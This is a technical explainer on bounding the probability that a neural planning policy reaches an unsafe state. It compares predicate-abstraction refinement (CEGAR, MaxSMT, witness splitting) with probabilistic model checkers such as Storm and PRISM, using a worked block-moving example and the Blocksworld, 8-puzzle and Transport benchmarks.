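# Comparing neural policy verifiers with probabilistic model checkers on safety bounds

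## Two ways to bound the probability that a neural policy becomes unsafe

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state of a system, such as which block a robot arm lifts next or whether a truck drives on. Engineers increasingly use neural networks as policies and train them by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves through trial and reward. A trained network can pass every test and still fail in some rare situation. Formal verification addresses this by proving a statement about all possible runs of the system. If the system also behaves randomly, because grippers slip and parts break, the statement is usually an upper bound on the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state under the policy.

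Such a statement covers whole runs, so it is harder to prove than a statement about one decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors compound.

Two kinds of tools can bound the probability that a neural policy becomes unsafe. Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, compute the probabilities of events in a formal model of a random system. They are general tools with no special support for neural networks. Abstraction-refinement verifiers for neural policies group states, bound the probability on the groups, and split groups where the bound is too loose. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends a verifier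 of this kind to random systems and compares it with five model checkers on the same planning problems.

### The problem, with a small example

Vinzent and colleagues consider systems with a finite list of variables, each holding a whole number from a fixed range. A state assigns a value to each variable. An action has a condition under which it applies and one or more possible outcomes, each with a probability.

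In an example system that moves blocks, the variable t counts the moves so far, from 0 to 5, and the variable d counts dropped blocks, from 0 to 2. The action "move" is available while t is below 5. It raises t by one and, with probability 0.1, drops a block, which raises d by one. The action "stop" changes nothing. The start condition is t = 0 and d = 0, and the unsafe condition is d = 2.

The policy is a tiny neural network that takes t as input. It scores "move" as ReLU(3 − t), where ReLU(x) equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and it scores "stop" as 0.5. The policy takes the action with the higher score. "Move" scores 3, 2 and 1 on the first three turns and 0 on the fourth, so the policy moves three times and then stops.

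A second drop happens if the first two moves fail (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), if only the first and third fail (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009), or if only the second and third fail (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009). The total probability is 0.028.

The policy-restricted system is what remains of the system when only the policy's chosen actions are available. In the example, only chance remains, so the result is a purely random process called the induced Markov chain. Often, some choices also remain open. Suppose the arm had two grippers, with drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and the policy chose "move" without choosing the gripper. Verification then assumes the worst case, in which an adversary makes the choices that neither the policy nor chance settles. The adversary would use the gripper with the higher drop rate every time, raising the probability from 0.028 to 0.104. The unsafety probability is the highest probability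 of reaching an unsafe state, over all adversaries and all states that satisfy the start condition.

If the model leaves out the policy, the adversary also chooses between "move" and "stop". In the one-gripper system, the worst case is then five moves, and the probability of at least two drops is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.0815. This is also a valid upper bound for the network, but it is nearly three times too high.

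### A threshold, an interval or the exact value

A user may want any of three answers about the same policy.

The most basic result is a yes or no. The user sets a threshold p_u, the largest probability of unsafety they will accept, and the tool determines whether the policy stays within it. With p_u = 0.05, the example policy is safe, but the system without the policy is not.

A bound interval gives more information because it includes both a proved lower bound and a proved upper bound on the unsafety probability. Under the policy, drops on both of the first two moves occur with probability 0.01, so 0.01 is a lower bound. Suppose a tool has also proved an upper bound of 0.271. The interval [0.01, 0.271] then shows that the policy is safe for every threshold of 0.271 or more and unsafe for every threshold below 0.01. It does not settle whether the policy is safe for thresholds between those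 values, including 0.05.

The exact probability, 0.028, is enough to determine whether the policy meets any given safety threshold. Model checkers usually approximate this value. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a probability up to some precision guarantee, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in Storm. Storm can also calculate with fractions and return the exact value, but it then solves fewer problems. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) ran the tool on 96 benchmark instances and solved 43 in exact mode, compared with 73 using the default engine. Fourteen of the failures in exact mode were problems that the mode does not support, and most of the rest ran out of memory.

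The kind of answer the user wants matters most for abstraction refinement. A verifier that refines abstractions can stop as soon as its upper bound falls to the threshold p_u, even if that bound is still far from the true probability. A model checker following its standard workflow builds the same model whether the threshold is 0.05 or 0.5.

### Model checking: build the states, then solve for the probabilities

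A model checker takes a description of the system in a modelling language such as PRISM's, or in JANI, a format that several tools share. From the start state, it computes every possible successor, then the successors of those, until it finds no new states. In the example, it finds fifteen states without the policy and nine with it: one with t = 0, two with t = 1, and three each with t = 2 and t = 3.

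Each state s then receives an unknown V(s), the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. If s is unsafe, V(s) = 1. Otherwise V(s) is the largest value, over the available actions a, of

Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the successors s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. These are the Bellman equations. In an induced Markov chain each state has a single action, and the maximum drops out.

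Value iteration solves the equations by setting V to 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recomputing each state's value from the current values of its successors. In the example, the first sweep raises V to 0.1 in the two states with one drop and moves remaining, and leaves it at 0 in the start state. The second sweep raises the start state's value to 0.01, the probability of becoming unsafe within two moves. The third raises it to 0.028, and further sweeps change nothing. In a system with loops, the values may get closer to the exact solution without ever reaching it, and the usual stopping rule can leave an error larger than the stated precision.

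*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes value iteration as the most common method in these tools because it scales well. It lists the main alternatives as linear programming and policy iteration, which improves a policy step by step until it is optimal. Value iteration can need exponentially many sweeps in the worst case, as *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, but on common benchmarks it often beats general-purpose linear-programming solvers. In a test by Volk and colleagues on a children's board game with 22,469 states, value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds.

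Memory is a more common obstacle than time. In tests by Hensel and colleagues, with limits of 30 minutes and 12 GB, Storm's default engine ran out of memory on sixteen instances and out of time on three.

That default is an explicit engine, which stores states one by one in a table of transitions, so its memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of transitions. A symbolic engine stores the whole system as a decision diagram, a branching graph in which repeated parts appear only once. The board game has 44,954 transitions, and its diagram needs 946 nodes. This compression depends on regularity in the model, and it can be lost during value iteration, whose arithmetic tends to make the diagrams grow. Hensel and colleagues found several instances that only Storm's symbolic engine, or a hybrid of symbolic and explicit storage, could solve. The explicit engine still solved the most instances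 of the three, partly because the purely symbolic one does not support 42 of the 96. PET and one of Storm's engines avoid building the whole system by exploring only the part that seems to matter for the answer.

Nothing so far involves a neural network. Storm can restrict a system to a policy that it has computed itself and stored as a list with one choice per state. A network is given as weights, which a general model checker can't take as input. Someone has to write a network encoding, which translates the network into the model checker's language, or find a way to avoid needing one.

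### Abstraction refinement: group the states, then split the groups

Predicate abstraction replaces individual states with groups of states. The user or the tool chooses yes-or-no conditions on the variables, such as d ≥ 2, and states that agree on every condition form a group. Each group inherits all the transitions of its members. The grouped system can therefore do everything the real one can, and usually more, so its worst-case probability of becoming unsafe is an upper bound on the real system's. *Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) combined this idea with automatic refinement for probabilistic systems without neural networks.

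Policy predicate abstraction applies the same grouping to the policy-restricted system. A group inherits a transition only if some member has it and the network picks that action there. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced the method for systems without probabilities. The method tests for each transition by passing a list of constraints to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy them all. In the example, to check whether "move" can lead from the group "not yet unsafe" to an unsafe state, the solver looks for whole numbers t and d within their ranges such that d < 2, t < 5, d + 1 ≥ 2 and ReLU(3 − t) > 0.5. The values t = 1 and d = 1 satisfy all four constraints, so the transition exists.

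If the abstraction uses only the unsafe condition, it has two groups of states, "unsafe" and "not yet unsafe". A state in the second group with d = 1 can enter the first with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. The abstraction doesn't record how many moves have passed, so the adversary can repeat that move forever, and the upper bound is 1.

Adding conditions that separate t = 0, t = 1, t = 2 and t ≥ 3 lowers the bound to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The solver finds no state with t ≥ 3 in which the network selects "move", so the risky move can happen at most three times. The bound is still far too high, because each of the three groups with t below 3 contains a state in which one drop has already happened, and the abstraction uses that state every time. At t = 0, no real run reaches that state, since a drop cannot come before the first move. The abstraction still counts it because a group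 contains every assignment of values that fits its conditions, reachable or not.

Adding the condition d ≥ 1 separates runs with one drop from runs with none. The abstraction now needs two drops in three moves to become unsafe, as the real system does, and the bound is 0.028.

| Conditions in use | Groups reached | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 2 | 2 | 1 |
| d ≥ 2, and t = 0, 1, 2 or at least 3 | 7 | 0.271 |
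| the same, and d ≥ 1 | 9 | 0.028 |

A user with a threshold of 0.3 could stop at the second row. The bound also depends on the neural policy. Without it, the conditions in the last row would still give a bound of 1, because the fourth and fifth moves both start in groups with t ≥ 3 and the abstraction could repeat them forever.

Choosing the conditions by hand would be impractical on a larger system, so counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates the choice. The version by Vinzent and colleagues starts with only the unsafe condition and computes the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state in the abstraction. If that probability is at most p_u, the policy is safe. If it is higher, the abstraction contains a counterexample, which is a start group and an adversary that together give a probability above p_u. The tool then lists the counterexample's most probable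 paths to an unsafe state and tests whether the real system can follow them. If the paths it can follow have a total probability above p_u in the real system, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it results only from the grouping, and the tool adds conditions to rule it out.

With p_u = 0.05, the most likely path in the first abstraction goes from the start to an unsafe state in a single drop, which no real run does. Working backwards from d ≥ 2 through one drop gives the condition d ≥ 1, so an automatic tool would probably find the conditions in a different order from the table. This first step would not change the bound, because the adversary could still wait for two drops over an unlimited number of moves. The bound would start to fall only when the tool began to split on t after examining paths with four or more moves, which are spurious because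 the network would have stopped by then.

### What makes each approach expensive

A model checker's work grows with the number of states. Nine states are easy to handle, but each new variable multiplies the count. Suppose the example also recorded ten yes-or-no facts about the blocks, which never change during a run and may start in any combination. The explicit engine would then have to handle 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 states. If neither the drops nor the network's scores depended on those facts, the abstraction would still need only the same nine groups. A symbolic engine might do nearly as well, since a decision diagram can leave out a variable that makes no difference.

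The networks that Vinzent and colleagues verify take every state variable as input. This would make little difference for a model checker that could call the network, because evaluating a network at one known state is quick. A verifier that uses abstraction has a harder task, because for each transition of each group it must determine whether the network picks a given action anywhere in a region of states. If the network's choice varies with the ten extra facts, the verifier may have to split groups on them too, and in the worst case each group ends up containing a single state.

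Region queries are hard because of the ReLUs. Each ReLU has two cases. In the example, the score of "move" is 3 − t in one case and 0 in the other. The solver has to handle both cases if a group contains every value of t, but only one case per group once the conditions separate t ≤ 2 from t ≥ 3. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 128 ReLUs and up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases. Marzari and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, and that the usual remedy of cutting the region into smaller pieces can take exponentially many solver calls.

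The abstraction method does keep each query short. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann emphasise in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that the solver reasons about the network one abstract transition at a time, never along a whole run. The queries also tend to become easier as refinement goes on. In experiments from 2022, Vinzent and colleagues found the network hardest to analyse when there were few conditions, because the regions were then large. Adding conditions made the regions smaller but increased the number of groups. On several benchmarks, abstraction with the policy started out slower than ordinary predicate abstraction but ended up faster, because fixing the policy cut off many groups, which the verifier then never had to visit.

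## How policy predicate abstraction computes upper and lower bounds

In each round of the refinement loop that Vinzent and colleagues developed for random systems, the tool first computes the worst-case unsafety probability in the abstraction, which is an upper bound on the real system's unsafety probability. If that bound is above the threshold p_u, the tool looks for runs of the real system that account for it, and the runs it confirms supply a lower bound.

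### Testing for transitions between groups

The tool needs each group's transitions to compute probabilities. A candidate transition consists of an action and a target group for each of the action's outcomes. The abstraction includes the candidate if the source group contains a state where the action's guard (the condition under which it applies) holds, the network picks the action, and every outcome lands in its target group.

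In the block-moving example, suppose d ≥ 2 is the only condition. The state with t = 1 and d = 1 gives the group "not yet unsafe" a transition in which a drop leads to an unsafe state. The state with t = 1 and d = 0 gives the group a second transition, in which the system stays in the group whether or not a block drops. The adversary can choose either transition each time the system is in the group. The test covers all outcomes together because separate tests would let the abstraction combine bad outcomes from different states, which would loosen the upper bound.

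With n conditions there are up to 2ⁿ groups, so an action with two outcomes has up to 4ⁿ candidate transitions from each group. The tool avoids trying them all by fixing every truth value it can infer. For instance, "move" can't make t ≥ 3 false once it is true, and any state with d ≥ 2 also has d ≥ 1. For the remaining candidates, Vinzent and colleagues described in 2022 a series of tests that starts with the one that needs the least computation. One of the tests checks only the guard and the outcomes, and if no state passes, the tool can discard the candidate without analyzing the network.

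The full test adds the network. Each hidden neuron gets one variable for the weighted sum of its inputs and one for its output. A linear equation defines the sum, and an if-then-else constraint covers the two cases of the ReLU. The last constraints require the score of the action in question to exceed that of every other action.

These constraints allow the network to pick an action whose guard fails, which ends the run, so a policy can count as safe because it stalls. A common remedy is an applicability filter, which takes the highest-scoring action among those that apply. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, extended the transition test to filtered policies. For every rival action, the test must cover two possibilities, that the rival has a lower score or that it does not apply. An action may come in several variants, such as one per gripper, and it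 fails to apply only if every variant's guard has at least one false part. With six variants and four parts to each guard, this can happen in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways, and a direct encoding lists them all. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead gave the solver one constraint per variant, or six constraints with five alternatives each in this example.

### Relaxing whole numbers to real numbers

A general solver such as Z3 can handle all of these constraints, but it is slow when they include a network. In the 2022 experiments, the tool could rarely build an abstraction with Z3 alone. It therefore sends network queries to Marabou, a solver made for neural networks. Marabou takes a ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, and determines whether any input satisfies them all. It uses the simplex method for the linear constraints and splits ReLUs into cases only when necessary. It also computes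 bounds on each neuron's input in the region, which may show that a ReLU has only one possible case there.

Marabou works with real numbers, whereas the state variables are integers. Dropping the integer requirement makes a query easier to satisfy, so if no real-valued assignment passes the test, no actual state does. If Marabou finds an assignment that passes and its values are all integers, then an actual state passes too. Otherwise, the question remains open.

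Branch and bound handles the other positive answers. Suppose a group contains the states with t = 2 and t = 3, and the network picks some action only for t between 2.2 and 2.8. Marabou might return t = 2.5. The tool then splits the query into two, one requiring t ≤ 2 and the other t ≥ 3. Neither has a solution, so the transition does not exist. If the network picked the action for t between 2.2 and 3.4, the query with t ≥ 3 would return t = 3 and confirm the transition.

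Every variable has a bounded range, so the splitting must end, and the answer is then exact. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues found that branch and bound took only slightly longer than accepting Marabou's real-valued solutions. Accepting them would still produce a valid upper bound, but possibly a looser one, because the abstraction could contain transitions that no state has.

### Searching for the worst case

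The tool then looks for the start group and the adversary that together give the highest probability of reaching an unsafe group. This adversary has more freedom than one in the real system, because it also chooses which of a group's transitions to follow, even if they come from different states.

Planning researchers call this problem MaxProb. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) defines it as finding the highest probability with which a planner can reach its goal, and a policy that achieves that probability. In verification, the unsafe states replace the goal and the adversary replaces the planner.

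Value iteration could solve the problem, but it would first have to compute every reachable group and all of its transitions, each of which may take several solver calls. Vinzent and colleagues instead use a heuristic search called FRET-LRTDP, which builds groups only as it needs them. The LRTDP part gives every new group an optimistic value, normally 1. It then simulates runs from the start, always following the transition that currently looks most likely to end in an unsafe state, and updates the values of the groups it visits with the Bellman equations. Once the values along the best choices have converged, it can ignore any transition whose optimistic value is lower than that of the best choice.

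Starting from optimistic values creates a problem with loops. In the block example, the network picks "stop" whenever t ≥ 3, and "stop" leads back to the same group. The Bellman equation for that group reduces to V = V, so a starting value of 1 never changes, and the search would give a policy that has stopped a probability of 1 of becoming unsafe. *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking And Planning* points out that standard heuristic search algorithms for probabilistic planning can't handle MaxProb directly, because they assume a more restricted class of problems. FRET (find, revise, and eliminate traps) handles these loops by checking after each search for sets of groups that the best choices never leave. If a set has no way out, FRET sets its value to 0. Otherwise, it merges the set into a single group so that only the ways out count, and runs the search again.

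The result is an exact worst-case probability for the abstraction and an adversary that only needs to be defined on the groups it can reach. If the probability is at most p_u, the tool reports that the policy is safe.

### Why a violation is a set of paths

If the worst-case probability exceeds p_u, the tool has to determine whether the real system's probability can also exceed p_u. In a system without probabilities, one path from a start state to an unsafe state proves a policy unsafe, but one path may not be enough when the system is probabilistic. For instance, the example policy's three unsafe paths have probabilities of 0.01, 0.009 and 0.009, so it takes all three to exceed a threshold of 0.02.

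An abstraction with loops can have infinitely many unsafe paths, but they don't all need checking, because if their total probability is above p_u, some finite number of them already exceeds it. Hermanns and colleagues used this fact in their 2008 method, which lists the paths of the abstract counterexample from most to least probable and then checks how much of their combined probability the real system can reproduce. Vinzent and colleagues do the same. Listing paths in this order is a shortest-path problem, since the most probable path has the smallest sum of −log p over its steps.

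The set can still become very large if the probability is spread over many unlikely paths. The largest set that Vinzent and colleagues reported in 2025, for a policy moving six blocks, contained 420,997 paths.

### Four reasons a counterexample can fail

A path in the abstraction may be impossible in the real system, whatever the policy does. The tool checks for this when it adds each path to the list, using an ordinary solver query without the network. If a path fails this check, some requirement along it cannot hold, such as a guard or the unsafe condition at the end. The tool traces this requirement backwards by computing its weakest precondition at each step, which is the condition that must hold before the step for the requirement to hold after it. This is how d ≥ 2 led back to d ≥ 1 in the block example. The tool adds the condition from every step as a predicate, so the next abstraction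 can track the requirement along the whole path.

The abstraction can overestimate the worst case by combining paths that are possible only from different start states. Suppose a truck reaches a fork on an icy road and slides onto the north road with probability 0.6 and onto the south road with probability 0.4. The bridge is out on one of the roads, and the start condition doesn't specify which. If the conditions describe only the truck's position, the group "on the north road" includes states in which the north bridge is out, and the group "on the south road" includes states in which the south bridge is out. The abstraction therefore gives a worst-case probability of 1 that the truck falls into the river. The true worst case is 0.6, because only one bridge is out in any start state.

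MaxSMT finds the largest probability that a set of paths can have from one start state. Unlike an ordinary SMT solver, a MaxSMT solver can leave optional constraints unsatisfied, and it maximises the total weight of those it satisfies. The start condition is compulsory, but each path adds an optional constraint that describes the start states from which the system can follow it, weighted by the path's probability. For the truck, the solver returns a start state in which the north bridge is out, with a total weight of 0.6.

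With a threshold of 0.7, this would show that the counterexample is spurious, because both paths are already on the list. In general, the tool adds the total probability of the unlisted paths to the MaxSMT result. If the sum is no higher than p_u, the counterexample is spurious. If it is higher, the tool lists more paths and tries again.

To correct the abstraction, the tool separates start states. It takes the best start state from MaxSMT and, for each path left out, one start state that allows that path. For each variable v, it adds a condition v ≤ c for every value c in these states except the largest. If b = 0 means that the north bridge is out and b = 1 means that the south bridge is out, the new condition is b ≤ 0. This splits the start states into two groups in the next round, and the bound falls to 0.6.

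The analysis uses the network only after MaxSMT finds a subset of paths that share a start state and have a total probability above p_u. A path that the system can follow may be impossible under the policy because the network would pick a different action at some point. Checking this exactly takes a lot of computation, since the query must include a copy of the network for every decision on the path. Vinzent and colleagues' 2023 method for systems without probabilities avoids such queries. It takes one concrete run along the path, evaluates the network at each state, and stops at the first state s where the network doesn't pick the action the path requires. The abstraction includes the path's transition at that point only because the same group contains another state, called the witness, where the network does pick that action.

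Witness splitting adds conditions that separate s from the witness. For each variable v in which they differ, the new condition is v < w if s has the smaller value and v > w if s has the larger one, where w is the witness's value of v. The tool also traces these conditions back along the path with weakest preconditions. The conditions only approximate the boundary between states where the network picks the action and states where it does not, because each condition compares one variable with one number and the boundary can have a complicated shape. The 2023 paper also tests separating s from all other states, but this rules out little more than a single run at a time.

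Finally, each path may be possible under the network even though no single start state allows all of them. Suppose both bridges in the truck example are out, and the truck can reach the river by either road from any start state. The network can stop the truck before a bridge, and it reads a variable that records whether the starting load was light or heavy. It drives onto the north bridge only with a light load and onto the south bridge only with a heavy one. Without the network, MaxSMT finds that one start state allows both paths, with a total probability of 1. With the network, the worst case is again 0.6.

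Ideally, a MaxSMT solver would include the network in its constraints and return 0.6 directly, but Vinzent and colleagues note that support for such queries is limited. They instead use a solver for neural networks to check whether there is one start state from which the network allows every path in the subset that MaxSMT selected. If there is, the counterexample is real and the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the tool takes a start state for each path under the policy and separates these states as before. Here, it would split light loads from heavy ones.

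### A refinement step in the block example

With p_u = 0.05, the first round of the block example adds the condition d ≥ 1 and leaves the upper bound at 1. The second round therefore has three groups: no drops, one drop and two drops.

The tool now lists unsafe paths in order of probability. The three paths with two or three moves have a total probability of 0.028. The three paths with four moves have a probability of 0.0081 each and raise the total to 0.0523. The system allows up to five moves, so all six paths are possible without the policy. The only start state is t = 0 and d = 0, so MaxSMT confirms the total of 0.0523. This exceeds the threshold, so the tool checks the network next.

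The paths with two and three moves pass. On each path with four moves, the last move starts from the state with t = 3 and d = 1, where the network scores "move" at 0 and picks "stop". The abstraction has this transition because the same group contains states with t = 0, 1 or 2, where the network picks "move". Suppose the witness is the state with t = 2 and d = 1. The two states differ only in t, so witness splitting adds the predicate t > 2. Tracing this condition back through three moves gives t > 1, t > 0 and t > −1, and the last is always true.

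The conditions now separate t = 0, t = 1, t = 2 and t ≥ 3, as well as the number of drops. In the third round, the upper bound is 0.028 and the tool reports that the policy is safe.

The choice of witness affects how quickly this happens. If the solver had returned the state with t = 0, the only useful new condition would have been t > 0. The states with t = 1 and t = 2 would still have shared a group with t = 3, so the risky move could have repeated forever in the abstraction, and the bound would have stayed at 1 for at least one more round.

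### What the algorithm guarantees

Vinzent and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates and that both of its answers are correct. A "safe" answer is correct because the abstraction includes everything the real system can do under the policy. An "unsafe" answer is correct because the tool gives it only after confirming that, under the network, a set of paths from a single start state has a total probability above p_u.

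The proof of termination requires a finite number of states, so variables must be whole numbers with bounded ranges. Every refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group. In the worst case, refinement continues until each group contains one state. The abstraction is then identical to the policy-restricted system and can't produce spurious counterexamples. With continuous variables, a tool could keep splitting groups forever, and Vinzent and colleagues leave such systems to future work. Even for finite systems, the theorem gives no bound on how long the process takes. The benchmark systems have too many states to enumerate, so a run that needed nearly one group per state would never finish in practice.

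Analyzing a single counterexample gives a weaker guarantee, because it can reject a real violation. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the abstraction has three unsafe paths, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In the system without the policy, A and C share a start state, and so do B and C, but A and B do not. MaxSMT selects A and C, which total 0.7. If the network rules out every start state that A and C share, the tool refines the abstraction. But the network may still allow B and C from the same start state, and their total of 0.6 would be a real violation. The tool misses it because it checks only the subset that MaxSMT selected.

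The tool can also miss a violation because it stops listing paths too soon. Once the listed paths have a total probability above p_u, it stops when it reaches a path with a probability below a fixed minimum (10⁻⁵ in the experiments). Without this rule, the list might never end. The rule was unimportant in practice because, in every experiment, the tool built its longest list while the total was still at or below p_u, when the minimum does not apply.

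Either kind of miss adds time but can't make the final answer wrong. After a miss, the tool treats the counterexample as spurious, adds conditions and runs another round, in which it can still find the violation.

### Moving the threshold to get an interval

Vinzent and colleagues also provide an incremental mode, which adjusts the threshold automatically instead of having the user choose it, and returns an interval of lower and upper bounds. It starts with the interval [0, 1], a threshold (0 by default) and a step size. Each new abstraction may lower the upper end of the interval, and each confirmed set of paths may raise the lower end. When the tool confirms a violation, it raises the threshold by one or more steps until the threshold is at or above the lower end, then continues with the same list of paths. When the upper end falls to or below the threshold, the tool lowers the threshold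 in the same way. When a counterexample is spurious, the tool refines the abstraction and keeps all earlier conditions. It stops when the interval is no wider than the step size.

The table follows this mode through the block example with a step size of 0.01, again assuming that the witness has t = 2.

| Round | Event | Next threshold | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Path with one drop is impossible; add d ≥ 1 | 0 | [0, 1] |
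| 2 | Path with two moves is real | 0.01 | [0.01, 1] |
| 2 | One path with three moves is real | 0.02 | [0.019, 1] |
| 2 | The other path with three moves is real | 0.03 | [0.028, 1] |
| 2 | Path with four moves is impossible under the network; split on t | 0.03 | [0.028, 1] |
| 3 | New abstraction has a worst case of 0.028 | none | [0.028, 0.028] |

With a step size of 0.05, the threshold would jump from 0 to 0.05 after the first real path. The tool would then reach the four-move paths before confirming the two three-move paths, and it would return [0.01, 0.028]. Both results are correct and within the requested width.

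If the tool runs out of time or memory, it returns the current interval, which is valid at every point in the run. If it stopped after the second round, for example, it would return [0.028, 1]. The user would learn that the policy is unsafe for every threshold below 0.028, because the tool has found real unsafe runs, but would have no useful upper bound, because the abstraction is still too coarse to bound the probability of the rest. If instead refinement goes well but the tool can't confirm any paths under the network, the upper end falls and the lower end remains at 0.

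A user who needs only one threshold can often get an answer sooner by fixing it, especially if it is far above the true probability, because a coarse abstraction may be enough. But a high fixed threshold can delay checking a counterexample against the network, because the tool waits until the listed paths' total probability exceeds the threshold. In the second round of the block example, a threshold of 0.5 would make the tool list eleven paths before finding one that fails, compared with four in the incremental run above. This is probably why, for one filtered policy that moves four blocks, the incremental mode proved a threshold of 0.5 while the fixed mode ran out of resources.

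## Blocksworld, 8-puzzle and Transport: the 2026 comparison with five model checkers

In March 2026, Vinzent and colleagues published a test of this algorithm and five probabilistic model checkers on 32 verification problems. Their tool, which implements policy predicate abstraction (PPA), completed 16. The model checkers completed one between them, and PPA solved that problem in less than half the time.

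### Three planning domains with random accidents

Twenty of the problems come from Blocksworld, a classic test domain in AI planning. A robot arm restacks four, six or eight blocks on a table until they match a target arrangement. Blocks may slip and land on the table, and a state is unsafe if the table holds more than a fixed number of blocks.

Eight problems use the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame to put them in order. Certain tile positions are unsafe, and a tile can move into one by chance. The other four problems use Transport, in which a truck delivers packages. The truck may drop a package whenever it loads more than one, and a dropped package counts as unsafe.

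Vinzent and colleagues built the original benchmarks in 2022 by adding unsafe conditions to existing planning problems, along with choices that the policy does not settle. The Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies were already trained with random accidents, but the verifier replaced each random event with a free choice by the adversary. A policy counted as unsafe if an accident could ever cause harm, however unlikely the accident was. The 2026 experiment keeps the probabilities and adds dropped packages to Transport, which previously had no random events.

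Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle usually have small state spaces. Four blocks can be arranged on a table in 73 ways, and the tiles of the 8-puzzle in 9! = 362,880. Vinzent and colleagues nevertheless call it infeasible to enumerate the states of any of the benchmarks, so the states in their versions must include more than positions. Move costs, which some of the policies take into account, may be part of the difference.

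The policies are neural networks trained with deep Q-learning to estimate the long-term reward of each action. Every network has two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer, though only two of the 32 problems use the largest size. Policies are called cost-aware or cost-ignoring depending on whether they take the cost of moves into account. The policy has an applicability filter in 13 of the problems.

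Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory on a 2.4 GHz AMD server processor.

### Why the comparison is with general model checkers

Vinzent and colleagues found no other verifier for neural policies in random systems that they could run on these problems. According to their survey, the existing methods assume continuous state variables and do not support integers. These methods also do not accept start conditions as complex as the ones here, or allow both chance and an adversary to affect the outcome after the policy has chosen an action.

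Several methods also solve a different problem. Zikelic and colleagues (2023) train new policies with guarantees, for systems with continuous actions. Bacci and Parker bound the probability of becoming unsafe within a fixed number of steps, and their later paper *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) describes this method as verification over a finite horizon. A bound for the first twenty steps is not an upper bound on the probability of ever becoming unsafe, so the exclusion is reasonable.

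Bacci and Parker also mention earlier work on neural policies that see only part of the state in discrete-state systems. Vinzent and colleagues do not discuss that work, though it might have been a closer match than the continuous methods, at least on problems where the adversary has no choices to make.

### Turning the network into an automaton

PPA reads the network from a file. In Vinzent's *PPAToolset*, the public repository for earlier versions of the tool, each problem consists of a JANI model of the system, a safety property, and a network that the property refers to. The five model checkers can't read such a file, so Vinzent and colleagues wrote each network as an automaton (a component with its own variables and steps) and added it to the model.

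The network automaton controls the system by synchronising with it on labels, so neither can take a step with a shared label alone. In the earlier block example, the network automaton would read t, compute the score of "move" in an internal step, compare it with the score of "stop", and offer only the winning label. At t = 2 it offers "move", so the system can't take "stop". If two grippers share the label "move", the system has two matching steps, and the model checker lets the adversary choose between them.

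This translation is correct in principle, but it adds states. A model checker's state holds the value of every variable in every automaton, including half-finished calculations. In the example, the nine states would become eighteen, because each would appear once before the network computes its score and once after.

Real networks have more intermediate values. If each internal step computes one neuron, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons takes 128 steps before it starts computing the scores. Every state in which the policy makes a decision becomes a chain of at least 129 states, each of which must also store the neuron values. Computing a whole layer per step would shorten the chain, but the states would be just as large.

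The standard 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, which fit in less than 2 MB. If a policy could reach all of them, and the encoding used one step per neuron and 32 bits per value, a model with layers of 16 neurons would have about 12 million states and need 1.5 GB for the neuron values alone. With layers of 64, it would have 47 million states and need 24 GB, six times the experiment's memory limit. These figures exclude the transitions, and the benchmark version of the puzzle is presumably larger.

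The number of states grows only by a constant factor, because a network's calculation has no random steps or choices. This growth is the main difficulty for an explicit engine. A symbolic engine has trouble representing weighted sums, because its decision diagram has to keep apart all the partial sums that lead to different results. Ten yes-or-no inputs with equal weights have 11 possible totals, but ten with unrelated weights can have 1,024. A trained network's weights are almost always unrelated in this sense.

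### Rounding the neurons can change the policy

ePMC and Modest accept variables with real-number values, so the authors could store neuron values in them directly. Storm, PRISM and PET don't. For these tools, the encoding rounds each neuron to a fixed precision, stores it as an integer, and computes the outputs with fractions.

| Model checker | Neuron values | Engines that Vinzent and colleagues tried |
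|---|---|---|
| ePMC | real | explicit, with value iteration |
| Modest | real | explicit; FRET-LRTDP |
| Storm | integer | explicit; symbolic; hybrids; abstraction refinement |
| PRISM | integer | explicit; symbolic; hybrids |
| PET | integer | partial exploration |

A small rounding error can change a decision when two scores are close. Suppose the network in the block example had a hidden neuron with the value ReLU(3.46 − t), scored "move" as 1.05 times that value, and scored "stop" as 0.5 as before. At t = 3 the neuron's value is 0.46 and "move" scores 0.483, so the policy stops after three moves. An encoding with one decimal place rounds the neuron's value to 0.5. "Move" then scores 0.525, and the encoded policy moves a fourth time. The unsafety probability rises from 0.028 to 0.0523, so with a threshold of 0.05 the answer changes from safe to unsafe.

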